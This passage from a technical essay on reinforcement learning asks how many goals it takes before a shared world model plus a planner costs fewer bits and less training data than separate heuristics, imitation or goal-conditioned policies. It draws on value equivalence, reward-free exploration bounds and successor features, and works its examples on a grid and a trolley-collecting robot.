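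Now take $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions. The functions are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The condition for policies is similar, but the weights can vary from state to state. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state, for a total of $Smk$. The models that satisfy all of these equations have a dimension of at most

$$S(SA - mk).$$

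In the grid, four policies cover all the others: always up, always down, always left and always right. With $m = 4$, the bound is $1{,}024 \times (4{,}096 - 4k)$, so each independent function lowers it by 4,096. It reaches about 2.1 million at 512 functions and zero at 1,024, when only the true model fits. If the agent considered only moving up, the bound could not fall below about 3.1 million, because the effects of the other three moves would never matter.

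The bound is loose when there are few functions because it leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to one. With $m = 4$ and $k = 1$, it equals the dimension of the full set, as if one function ruled nothing out. When probabilities are required to add up to one, 1,023 functions are enough to determine the model, provided that no weighted sum of them is the same at every state.

This calculation represents each goal by the functions the planner uses for it, which are the goal's own value function and usually several intermediate functions computed along the way. A new goal requires more from the model if any of these functions is independent of those the model already handles.

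A value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones places no new requirements on the model. Suppose a robot follows a fixed patrol, and we have evaluated the patrol with one reward for visiting the kitchen and another for visiting the laboratory. A third reward that counts both visits has a value function equal to the sum of the first two. A model that gives the right updates for those two functions also gives the right update for their sum.

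Some combinations of goals still need extra bits. If the robot has to reach whichever of two rooms is closer, the room it should head for depends on where it is. The value of each state is then the larger of its values for the two rooms instead of their sum, and taking the larger value usually gives an independent function.

We can therefore replace $M$ with $M_n$, the size of the smallest model that is adequate for the first $n$ goals. A complete model is adequate for any set of goals, so $M_n$ is never larger than $M$, and using $M$ in the formula may overestimate the break-even number but won't underestimate it. $M_n$ can't shrink when a goal is added. Each new goal adds $G$ bits plus any increase in $M_n$ to the planner, and $H$ bits to the heuristics.

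The dimension bound measures how much freedom there is to choose a model. It does not determine $M_n$, because the simplest available model might be no shorter than the true one. In the grid without lights, the wall map takes 2,048 bits and already fits every goal. A single goal allows a huge set of alternatives, but they are only useful if at least one is shorter than the wall map.

### Better use of a small model

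Grimm and colleagues tested whether value equivalence helps when a model has limited capacity. They collected data with random actions and trained some models by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. They trained others to minimise errors in the planning updates. They then used each model to produce a policy and tested it in the real environment.

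The value-equivalent models led to better policies in a four-room grid and in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object. The advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted. They also performed better in cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where both the models and the value functions were neural networks.

Maximum likelihood can miss a suitable model. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one adjustable number per state, the chance of staying there. The model divides the remaining probability equally among the other states. Maximum likelihood sets each number to the true chance of staying. If the planner only uses the chance of reaching one particular state, it may be possible to set the numbers so that those predictions are exact, while predictions the planner never uses become less accurate.

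*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement further. The model must give each policy its correct value function, but it need not give the correct update for arbitrary functions. With one reward, many models can meet this condition for every policy, and any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment. In the grid with lights, for example, the model could predict any behaviour for the lights without affecting the plan.

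They also linked this idea to MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the errors in its model's value functions. Their modification to this training gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games.

### How many goals determine the whole model

An agent with one goal can ignore a great deal, but surprisingly few goals may require a complete model. Letcher and colleagues worked out how many goals it takes to determine the transition function from each goal's exact action values.

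In a finite deterministic environment, almost any choice of rewards gives every state a different value, so the action values for one goal are enough to identify which state each action leads to. A goal that rewards a single cell is less informative, because all cells at the same distance from it have the same value. A model could have two such cells mixed up and still produce correct plans for that goal. On a grid without walls, two of these goals are enough if they are in neighbouring corners, because the distances to those corners identify every cell.

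Letcher and colleagues show that if an action can lead to any state with any probability, as many goals as there are states are enough. Far fewer are needed if each action has at most $N$ possible results. Then, for almost any choice of rewards, $N - 1$ goals are enough if we know which results are possible, and $2N - 1$ if we don't. On the slippery grid, where $N$ is 5, that means four or nine goals.

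They tested this on three versions of FourRooms, a small grid divided into connected rooms. One goal was enough for an almost perfect model of the deterministic version. A version with wind that can push the agent off course took four goals, and one with random teleportation took 20.

These numbers are much smaller than the 1,024 functions in the grid example because Grimm and colleagues' bound assumes nothing about which transitions are possible. In a world with simple local dynamics, the model may therefore have to be complete after only a few goals, and treating $M$ as fixed is reasonable. $M$ is more likely to keep growing in a world where actions have many possible results.

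Evaluating one goal in more ways cannot always replace adding goals. Letcher and colleagues describe environments in which no single reward determines the transition function, even if we know its action values for every policy and discount factor.

The requirements are also weaker if the model only has to choose the right actions. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the reward depends only on the state. In the true environment, action $a$ leads from state 0 to state 1 with a probability of 20%, and action $b$ with 60%. An alternative model puts these at 40% and 50%. From state 1, action $b$ is also more likely than $a$ to keep the agent there, in both the environment and the model. The best action is therefore $b$ whenever state 1 has the higher reward and $a$ whenever state 0 does. The alternative model chooses correctly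 for every possible reward on the states, even though its probabilities are wrong.

More detailed rewards reveal more about the environment. Batra shows that if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, the models with the right optimal actions still form a family of dimension $S(S-1)$, provided every transition has nonzero probability. With four actions, that is a quarter of the dimension of the full set. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the optimal actions determine the transition probabilities in every state where the agent has at least two actions.

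Most of the goals in our grid are rewards on states, the least informative of these three kinds. A planner for such goals could therefore store inaccurate probabilities without ever choosing a worse action. Batra warns that such a model may fail if we use it to predict transitions or to plan for a different kind of reward.

### Models that keep only what the tasks need

Recent work on world models increasingly chooses what to store based on how the model will be used. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) classifies models by the purpose of their *latent state*, the internal summary they use to make predictions. Storing more information doesn't in itself make this summary better. A model for control needs to distinguish situations that call for different actions, while a model for memory needs to retain facts that are no longer visible.

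This saving makes the model less flexible. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a state with enough information to rank the actions of one policy may not have enough to estimate forces, generate a view from another angle or pursue a different objective. A model that omits the lights in our grid would need new information if the agent later had to wait in a lit cell.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, built MIST-WM, a system that learns a mask for each task to select the latent state variables the task needs. The training objective favours masks that preserve enough information to predict the task's rewards. It also penalises large masks and favours variables that carry information about the task. The latent state can grow when the agent moves to a new task, so the model's size is not fixed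 in advance.

They examined the result in a simulated robot cube-stacking task, where they could compare the learned variables with the true ones. The system recovered the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper almost one to one. It failed to identify the size of the objects, which never changed, and whether the gripper was open or closed. A robot that picks things up would normally need that last variable, so its omission shows how hard it is to find a small sufficient state.

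MIST-WM learned from less data than the other systems on most of the robot and locomotion tasks tested, but TD-MPC2 did better on Reacher-Hard, in which a jointed arm must reach a small target. Removing the mask caused the largest drop in performance on new combinations of tasks, so the smaller state seems to have helped with transfer as well as efficiency. Feng and colleagues measured task performance rather than description length, so we can't get a value of $M_n$ from their results.

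Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested more directly how training targets affect what a model stores. The environment had four hidden quantities that changed over time. The model received images that showed these quantities along with a much more conspicuous distraction. Vakalis trained models to reconstruct these images and to predict between one and four independent combinations of the hidden quantities, and checked how many of the quantities a linear readout could recover from the latent state.

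The number of quantities recovered matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight in training did not add a second quantity. This is similar to Grimm and colleagues' result that only independent functions add constraints on a model, but the finding here concerns what a network learned. The same pattern appeared when the model's value function supplied the targets.

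In another environment, all four quantities were visible in every image. The model stored all of them just by learning to reconstruct the images, and value targets added nothing. More goals should therefore enlarge a model only if they require information that it doesn't already learn from the rest of its training.

General training in prediction can also miss something that a later goal needs. In a further experiment, Vakalis used a hidden coefficient that the model could infer only by combining observations over time. Inferring it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and none of the five models trained on prediction alone stored it. When Vakalis added the coefficient as a training target, models with the same design and data could learn it. Vakalis describes this result as exploratory, and it comes from one environment, but it is a reason to doubt that a model trained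 before the goals are known will contain everything they require.

### Common mistakes in the count

For a single goal, the planner needs 3,058 bits, compared with 2,048 for the heuristic. The planner's total consists of the 1,000-bit search program, the wall map and the name of the goal. The easiest mistake is to leave out the model and compare only the search program with the heuristic, which makes search appear shorter even for one goal.

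The opposite mistake is to count the model again for every goal. The planner then appears to need 1,000 bits for the search program and 2,058 bits per goal, which is always more than separate heuristics need at 2,048 bits each. This calculation would be right if every goal had its own layout of walls.

Another mistake is to compress the model but leave the heuristics as plain tables. In the grid, this makes the wall map look worthwhile at two goals, when it needs about six if "move towards the goal" is right in 95% of cells. Compressing the heuristics but leaving the model as a table of transitions can bias the comparison towards the heuristics.

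Finally, we need to compare model sizes in bits, not parameters. Suppose a neural network predicts every move in the grid with 10,000 parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes 160,000 bits, compared with 40,960 for the table of moves, and needs 79 goals before sharing it takes fewer bits than storing separate heuristics. If we can round each parameter to 4 bits without changing the predictions, the network takes 40,000 bits and needs only 21 goals.

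## Counting the training data that sharing saves

An agent has to learn where the walls are before it can store a map of the grid. If moves are deterministic, it can try each of the four moves once in each of the 1,024 cells, and those 4,096 observations let it plan a route to any goal. An agent that copies an expert has to see the expert's move in each of the 1,023 cells other than the goal, and it needs a new set of moves for every goal. Four goals take 4,092 expert moves and five take 5,115, so exploring needs less data when there are five or more goals. Covering all 1,024 goals would take more than a million expert moves.

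The result of a move doesn't depend on the goal, but the expert's choice of move does. A planner could also learn from an expert's route, because it shows where each move led, but the route includes little information about the parts of the grid that good routes avoid.

If the results of actions depend partly on chance, trying each move once isn't enough, and some states may be hard to reach. Most of the theory on sharing data deals with this harder case.

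### Exploring before the goals are known

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data an agent needs if it explores first and receives its goals afterwards. They count data in episodes, which are runs of $H$ steps from a starting state. (From here on, $H$ is a number of steps, not the size of a heuristic.) There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A policy is *$\epsilon$-optimal* if its expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

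Ignoring constants, logarithms and a second term that matters less when $\epsilon$ is very small, they showed that about

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes are enough to find an $\epsilon$-optimal policy for every possible reward, with high probability. The number of rewards does not appear in the formula. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses each new reward after seeing how the agent handled the earlier ones.

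In the exploration phase, the agent goes through every combination of state and step. For each one, it gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there as often as possible. It then repeatedly picks a policy at random from all those it has found, follows it for an episode and records what happens.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can ignore them. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it with a probability of at least $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. With $S = 100$ states, $H = 10$ steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this threshold is one episode in 200,000. At most $SH$ pairs of state and step fall below it, and reaching one can change an episode's reward by at most $H$, so ignoring them all lowers the expected reward by at most $\epsilon/2$.

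In the planning phase, the agent estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times that taking a given action in a given state led to a given next state. Any standard planning method can then find a policy for whatever reward the agent receives. The estimates may be inaccurate for states that the agent rarely reached, but the model predicts the total reward of every policy to within $\epsilon$.

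*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) reduced $H^5$ to $H^4$ with a simpler method. The agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its model's predictions could be for any policy and reward. It explores wherever this bound is highest, and stops when the bound at the start of an episode falls to $\epsilon/2$.

### How many tasks repay the exploration

Learning a single task takes less data if the agent knows the reward from the start. Jin and colleagues put the requirement at about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and proved that preparing for every reward takes at least about $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$, which is $S$ times as many. If the dynamics can change from one step of an episode to the next, both counts contain $H^3$ instead of $H^2$, and the ratio stays the same. For that case, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*,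 proved that preparing for arbitrary rewards takes at least $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 achieves this minimum.

An agent that learns its tasks separately and discards its data each time must collect a full single-task dataset for every task. Exploring once therefore takes less data after roughly $S$ tasks. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the exploration data as collected up front and spread across later tasks. In the worst case, for an environment as large as the grid, exploring once would start to save data only after about 1,000 tasks.

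The factor of $S$ comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. With one known reward, it only needs the expected value of the next state, a single average, but to prepare for every reward it needs the probability of each possible next state. In Jin and colleagues' proof, every action in certain states leads to one of many rooms with nearly equal probability. A later task could put rewards in any combination of those rooms, so the agent has to keep its total error across these probabilities small.

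The proof depends on actions with many possible results, but on the slippery grid each move has at most five. If the agent knew which five, it would need to estimate only four probabilities per move instead of 1,023, so the model should increase the training data needed by a factor closer to five than to 1,000. This rough estimate suggests that a shared model can start saving training data after far fewer goals when the dynamics are local.

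Kaufmann and colleagues compared exploration with and without a known reward in a simulated chain of 31 states. The agent started in the middle, the reward was at the right-hand end, and each move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way. An agent that could observe rewards explored mainly the right-hand side, and its estimate of the best achievable reward improved fastest. The reward-free agent explored the whole chain and did almost as well as one that could sample any state on demand, while an agent that moved at random failed to reach the ends. Exploring the left-hand side wasted data when there was only one task, but a second task with its reward at the left-hand end would have needed that data.

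### Linear environments

The factor of $S$ disappears in *linear* environments, which Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*. In these environments, a known list of $d$ numbers, called features, describes each combination of a state and an action. The probability of each next state is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Experience in one state therefore helps predict what will happen in others with similar features, and there can be infinitely many states.

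Wagenmaker and colleagues found an algorithm that prepares for every reward in about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes. They also proved that even one known reward can require about $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$. Both formulas contain $d^2$ and neither contains $S$, so preparing for every reward takes at most about $H^3$ times as many episodes as one reward can require. With ten steps per episode, $H^3$ is 1,000, so the formulas alone don't rule out a break-even number of several hundred tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect further work to close the gap between the formulas.

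Their result reduces the data needed to explore an environment when a few features describe many states. It does not help without such structure, because although we can describe any finite environment with one feature for each state-action pair, $d$ is then $SA$ and $d^2$ is $A$ times as large as $S^2A$. The features also have to be correct, and Steier warns that features from an arbitrary deep network violate this assumption.

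### A fixed list of tasks

Few agents need to be ready for every possible reward. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses a number of rewards that grows exponentially with $S$, and they left open whether an agent would need less data for a shorter list of rewards fixed in advance.

In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed that their algorithm, UCBZero, learns $N$ tasks from about $\log(N)H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For each task, it needs only a noisy sample of the reward for every transition it has recorded, not a formula for the reward.

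The number of tasks makes little difference to this total. In the full formula, $\log N$ is added to another logarithm, which is about 35 for 100 states, four actions, ten steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a 10% chance of failure. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so learning 1,000 tasks with a shared model needs about a fifth more exploration than learning one, whereas learning them separately would need 1,000 times as much as learning one.

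If the agent knows the rewards only from samples, it needs more episodes as the number of tasks $N$ grows, because with more reward functions to estimate, at least one estimate is more likely to be badly wrong by chance. Zhang, Ma and Singla proved that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to $\log N$, so no fixed amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of such tasks. If the agent knows the reward functions exactly, the number of episodes it needs has a limit, because two tasks with nearly the same rewards can use the same policy.

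Ridel and Cohen studied lists whose length is at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. For these, the main term is $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$, the same order as for one task. However, their formula also has the term $H^4S^2A/\epsilon$, which is larger unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(HS)$. With 100 states and ten steps, the saving therefore requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.001 or less.

These results strengthen the case for sharing data but weaken the case for a full model, because UCBZero is model-free and never estimates transition probabilities. While it explores, it keeps a score for each action in each state, with a bonus for actions it has tried less often, and chooses the action with the highest score. Afterwards it goes through the recordings once for each task, adding that task's rewards and updating a separate set of action values, which produces $N$ separate policies.

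Separate heuristics can therefore share their training data even if they share nothing at run time. The planner may still take fewer bits, since UCBZero's output grows with every task. But if the designers know the list of tasks in advance, a shortage of data alone is no reason to expect training to produce a world model. If a new task is added later, a model-free agent that has kept its recordings can reuse them to learn it, while an agent with a model can discard the recordings and still plan for the new task.

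### Comparing a planner with an imitator

Many robots learn by imitating expert demonstrations instead of by trial and error. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares an imitator with a planner on $N$ tasks that have the same dynamics but different rewards. Both receive $K$ episodes in total. The imitator observes the expert's actions but no rewards. The planner explores without observing the expert and can calculate the reward for any task.

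Their Theorem 1 uses Jin and colleagues' result for the planner. If $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes reduce the error to $\epsilon$, then $K$ episodes reduce it to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{K}}$$

on every task. This doesn't depend on $N$. For any imitator, however, there is a set of tasks on which its average error is at least about $HSN/K$, up to a maximum of about $H$.

In this set of tasks, the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. One action in each state earns a reward of 1 at every step, the others earn nothing, and the right action is random for each state and task. The imitator has only $K/N$ demonstrations per task on average, so some starting states are missing from each task's demonstrations. It can only guess in those states, because the right actions in other tasks' demonstrations are unrelated. The training-budget formula similarly assumes that each task has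 a completely different policy.

To reduce its error to $\epsilon$, the planner needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and the imitator needs at least about $HSN/\epsilon$. Setting these equal gives

$$N = \frac{H^4SA}{\epsilon}.$$

For $H = 10$, $S = 100$, $A = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $10{,}000 \times 100 \times 4 / 0.1$, or 40 million tasks. Both learners would then need about 400 billion episodes.

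The threshold rises with the required accuracy because the imitator's error bound shrinks faster with more data. In this formula, ten times as many episodes divide the imitator's error by ten, but the planner's by only about three.

### Why 40 million is probably too high

The planner's formula gives an upper bound, a number of episodes that is enough in any environment, while the imitator's gives a lower bound for one difficult set of tasks. Comparing the two can't establish *World Action Planner*'s conclusion that imitation is better below the threshold, because a planner may need far fewer episodes than its upper bound.

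The two formulas also describe different worst cases. Planning needs the most data when actions have many possible results. In the tasks that are hard for the imitator, every action leaves the agent where it is, so observing each action once in each state is enough to learn a correct model. If all the tasks were like this, a planner could need less data than the imitator with far fewer than 40 million tasks.

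Better exploration algorithms lower the threshold too. With the same values of $H$, $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$, the improvements from $H^5$ to $H^4$ and then $H^3$ give the following results:

| Episodes that are enough for the planner | Value | Threshold in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 400 billion | 40 million |
| $H^4S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 40 billion | 4 million |
| $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 4 billion | 400,000 |

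The first row leaves out the second term in Jin and colleagues' formula, $H^7S^4A/\epsilon$. At these values, that term is 100,000 times as large as the first, so their algorithm does not guarantee the 40 million figure. The bounds for the algorithms behind the other two rows don't include this term.

Including the missing constants makes the thresholds less favourable to planning. With the constants from the proof, the imitator's minimum is about 2,700 demonstrations per task instead of 10,000, which raises every threshold nearly fourfold. Kaufmann and colleagues' formula has a constant of more than 800, although much of that may reflect the method of proof. The formulas are better evidence of what the threshold depends on than of its value. In the robot experiments in *World Action Planner*, planning beat imitation with far fewer tasks than in any row of the table.

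### Who supplies the rewards

The planner in Theorem 1 can calculate the reward for a task it has never practised, and this matters more than its knowledge of the dynamics. If we gave the imitator the full transition function in the difficult set of tasks, it would learn only that the agent never moves, and it would still have to guess in states without a demonstration.

Now suppose the planner has to learn each task's reward from experience, and the rewards have nothing in common. It then has to visit a state during a task to find out which action that task rewards there. Zhang, Huang and Du show that the planner's error has the same lower bound as the imitator's, $HSN/K$, so the advantage of planning disappears.

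In the grid, a planner can calculate the reward from the name of the goal cell alone. The robot system uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to judge whether a predicted image shows a completed task. A test is harder to find for a task such as arranging a desk the way its owner likes, and a planner might have to learn each owner's preferences separately.

Zhang, Ma and Singla's agent also has to learn its rewards from samples, but the exploration it needs grows only with $\log N$ because it receives a reward sample for each of the $N$ tasks on every recorded transition. In Theorem 1, an episode provides rewards for only one task. How much extra exploration unknown rewards require therefore depends on whether someone can score old recordings for new tasks. If people have to do the scoring, 1,000 tasks still require 1,000 scores for each transition, even though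 the agent needs little extra exploration.

A planner can avoid some of this work if the rewards have a common structure. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' linear environments, if the rewards are also linear in the features, the planner only needs the rewards for transitions it has already observed. Otherwise, it must be able to look up the reward for every state, action and step. In a second theorem in *World Action Planner*, the planner learns how rewards depend on known features of the tasks, so it can predict the rewards of new tasks.

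## Comparing with a single policy that takes the goal as input

The comparisons so far have mainly been between the planner and agents that learn each goal separately, which are weak baselines. In principle, an agent could prepare for any task by listing every possible reward to some level of precision and learning a policy for each. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, dismiss this option as impractical because it ignores the relationships between tasks. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c already knows a way from a to c.

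A goal-conditioned policy can exploit such relationships. Like the planner, it spreads shared knowledge over all its goals, but it doesn't need to search.

### The number of goals cancels out

Let $U$ be the number of bits in a goal-conditioned policy. With $n$ goals, the policy and the names of its goals take $U + nG$ bits, while the planner takes $M + C + nG$. Since $nG$ is the same in both, there is no break-even number of goals if $U$ is fixed. Extra goals favour the planner only if they make the policy grow by more than the world model does.

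A planner takes in a state and a goal and returns an action, so it is itself a goal-conditioned policy. The shortest goal-conditioned policy is therefore never longer than the planner. The policy needs more bits only if something rules out such a compact program. In a neural network, this could be a fixed number of layers with no loop, or a training process that fails to find the program.

### Learning one function of state and goal

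*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) trains a single network to estimate the value of any state for any goal. Its most efficient method starts with a table of values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It gives each state and each goal a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the value in the table. It then trains one network to produce the lists for states and another to produce the lists for goals, so that the agent can estimate values for state-goal pairs missing from the table.

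The method was tested in Lava World, a small grid with deadly cells and doors that teleport the agent to the next room. In a version with two rooms, it learned about ten times faster than a method trained on the values directly. In a 7-by-7 room, lists of seven numbers were enough for about 90% of the best possible performance. Longer lists made the values more accurate but soon stopped improving the agent's behaviour, which depends mostly on how the moves are ranked.

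Suppose seven numbers were also enough in our 32-by-32 grid. To compare moves without predicting where they lead, the agent needs a list of seven numbers for each of the 4,096 combinations of cell and move. At 16 bits per number, these lists take 458,752 bits, and each goal adds 112. The shared policy therefore takes fewer bits than separate heuristic tables once there are at least 237 goals. For all 1,024 goals, it takes 573,440 bits, far less than the roughly 2.1 million for separate tables but far more than the 13,288 for the planner with the wall map.

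The networks also handled goals they had not trained on. When Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the goals, the agent behaved reasonably well on the other half. In a four-room grid, an agent trained only on goals in three rooms could still reach goals in the fourth. It had encountered the fourth room's cells as states during training, and the networks described states and goals with the same features. In *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) attribute this kind of generalisation to the network's ability to interpolate, which may fail for goals unlike those in training.

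### Learning from goals reached by accident

An agent that seldom reaches its goal seldom receives a reward to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, get around this by relabelling failed attempts:

1. The agent receives a goal, acts for one episode and records what happens.
2. It stores every step with the original goal and reward.
3. It picks a state that it did reach, such as the last one, and stores every step again as if that state had been the goal, with the rewards recalculated.
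4. It trains on both sets of records.

If a robot sets out for room 214 and ends up at room 310, it now has an example of how to reach room 310. Relabelling the attempt with the goal it reached is valid because the results of actions don't depend on the goal, which is also why a planner can reuse its world model. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

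Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the benefit of relabelling with a row of $n$ switches. Each action flips one switch, and the agent has to produce a given pattern of on and off. A standard model-free algorithm succeeded only with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With relabelling, the same algorithm handled 50 switches, which have about $10^{15}$ patterns.

Relabelling removes part of the planner's advantage in training data. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a demonstration helped the imitator only with the task it came from. But a relabelling agent can use one episode for many goals, if it can tell which goals a state satisfies and recalculate the reward. Later methods learn more from each episode by using the structure of the goals, as two of the variants in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) do.

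### Learning which states are reachable

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a goal-conditioned policy without rewards by treating the problem as classification. A network called a *critic* takes a state, an action and a second state, and predicts whether the second state came later in the same recording. It learns from positive examples, where the second state did come later, and negative examples, where the second state is drawn at random from the data.

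The critic represents the state and action with one list of numbers and the possible future state with another, and its score is the product of the lists, entry by entry, added up. With ideal training, the score for a goal $g$ is

$$f(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ at a random later time, with sooner times more likely. The denominator is how common $g$ is overall. Suppose $g$ makes up 2% of later states in general, 6% after moving left and 3% after moving right. The score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for left and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ for right, so the agent should move left. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

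Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this score corresponds to an action value for reaching the goal. A second network learns to pick actions with high scores, so the agent doesn't have to plan. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) describes a variant that measures the distance between the two lists instead of multiplying them.

The probabilities reflect how the agent behaved in the data, averaged over the goals it was pursuing. If it mostly wandered, the move that most often led to the goal may not be the start of the shortest route. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore repeatedly collect data with the improved policy and retrain the critic.

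Relabelling and contrastive learning both suit goals of reaching some state. They don't cover goals whose reward accumulates along the way, such as "deliver the parcel but stay away from wet floors".

### Successor features in two rooms

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, handle more general rewards. They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known quantities, called features. The tasks share the features $\phi$ and differ only in the weights $w$:

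$$r = \phi_1w_1 + \phi_2w_2 + \dots + \phi_dw_d.$$

For each stored policy $\pi$, the agent learns the expected discounted total of every feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. These totals are the *successor features*, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$. Since rewards are weighted sums of features, total rewards are weighted sums of successor features:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

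Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's action value on the new task. The agent can calculate it from $d$ weights, without further experience or search.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall between two rooms. It can enter one room and take one trolley, and the features are the numbers of letters and parcels it collects. The left room has one trolley with 10 letters and another with 8 parcels. The right room has one trolley with 6 letters and 6 parcels, and another with 10 parcels. We ignore discounting.

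The robot has two stored policies. The letter policy, learned with weights $(1, 0)$, goes left and takes the 10 letters. The parcel policy, learned with weights $(0, 1)$, goes right and takes the 10 parcels. Each policy also specifies what to do in the other room. In the right-hand room, the letter policy takes the mixed trolley, because no other trolley there has letters.

A new task values letters and parcels equally, so its weights are $(1, 1)$. In the hall, the robot compares four options:

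| First move | Policy followed afterwards | Letters | Parcels | Value with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Letter policy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Left | Parcel policy | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Letter policy | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Right | Parcel policy | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best option is to go right, as the parcel policy would. In the right-hand room the robot compares the policies again, and the letter policy is now better, by 12 to 10. The robot collects 12 items by switching policies, while either policy alone would collect 10. Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing actions *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that if the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy in every state.

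It may still fall short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose the left-hand room also had a trolley with 9 letters and 7 parcels. Neither stored policy would take it, because another trolley in that room has more letters and another has more parcels. The successor features would therefore not change, so the robot would still collect 12 items. A planner that knew what was on the trolleys would collect 16.

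The possible loss depends on how different the new task is from the stored ones. With exact successor features, Barreto and colleagues show that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j\lVert w-w_j\rVert,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the features at any step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $w_j$ are the weights of the stored tasks. If $\phi_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound is 20 times the distance to the nearest stored task, so it is only informative for tasks that are very close.

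Each new goal adds only $d$ weights, but the stored policies can take up a lot of space. In our grid, storing two successor features for every cell and move takes 131,072 bits per policy at 16 bits per number, which is 64 times the size of a plain heuristic. Rewarding arrival at an arbitrary cell would require one feature per cell, or 1,024 features. Each policy would then need about 4.2 million numbers, as many as the full table of transition probabilities. Successor features therefore save bits only when a few features and a few policies cover many tasks.

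### From a few stored policies to every weighting

*Universal successor features* replace a few stored policies with one network that also takes a list of weights $z$ as input. The network learns a policy for each $z$ and that policy's successor features. When a new reward arrives, the agent uses linear regression on a sample of states to find the weights that best reproduce the reward from the features, then follows the corresponding policy. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that recent systems still do this.

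If training succeeds completely, the policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features. In the trolley example, given the weights $(1, 1)$, it would take the trolley with 16 items.

Someone still has to choose the features, and *forward-backward representations* avoid this by learning them from the environment. For each policy $\pi_z$, they approximate the *successor measure*, the expected discounted number of future visits to every state. The approximation is a product of two learned lists of $d$ numbers:

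$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The forward list $F$ describes where the agent will go from its current state and action, the backward list $B$ describes a state $s'$ it might visit, and $\rho(s')$ is how common that state is in the data. To convert a reward into $z$, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over the data. To reach a single state $g$, it can use $z = B(g)$. In either case, it then picks the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$.

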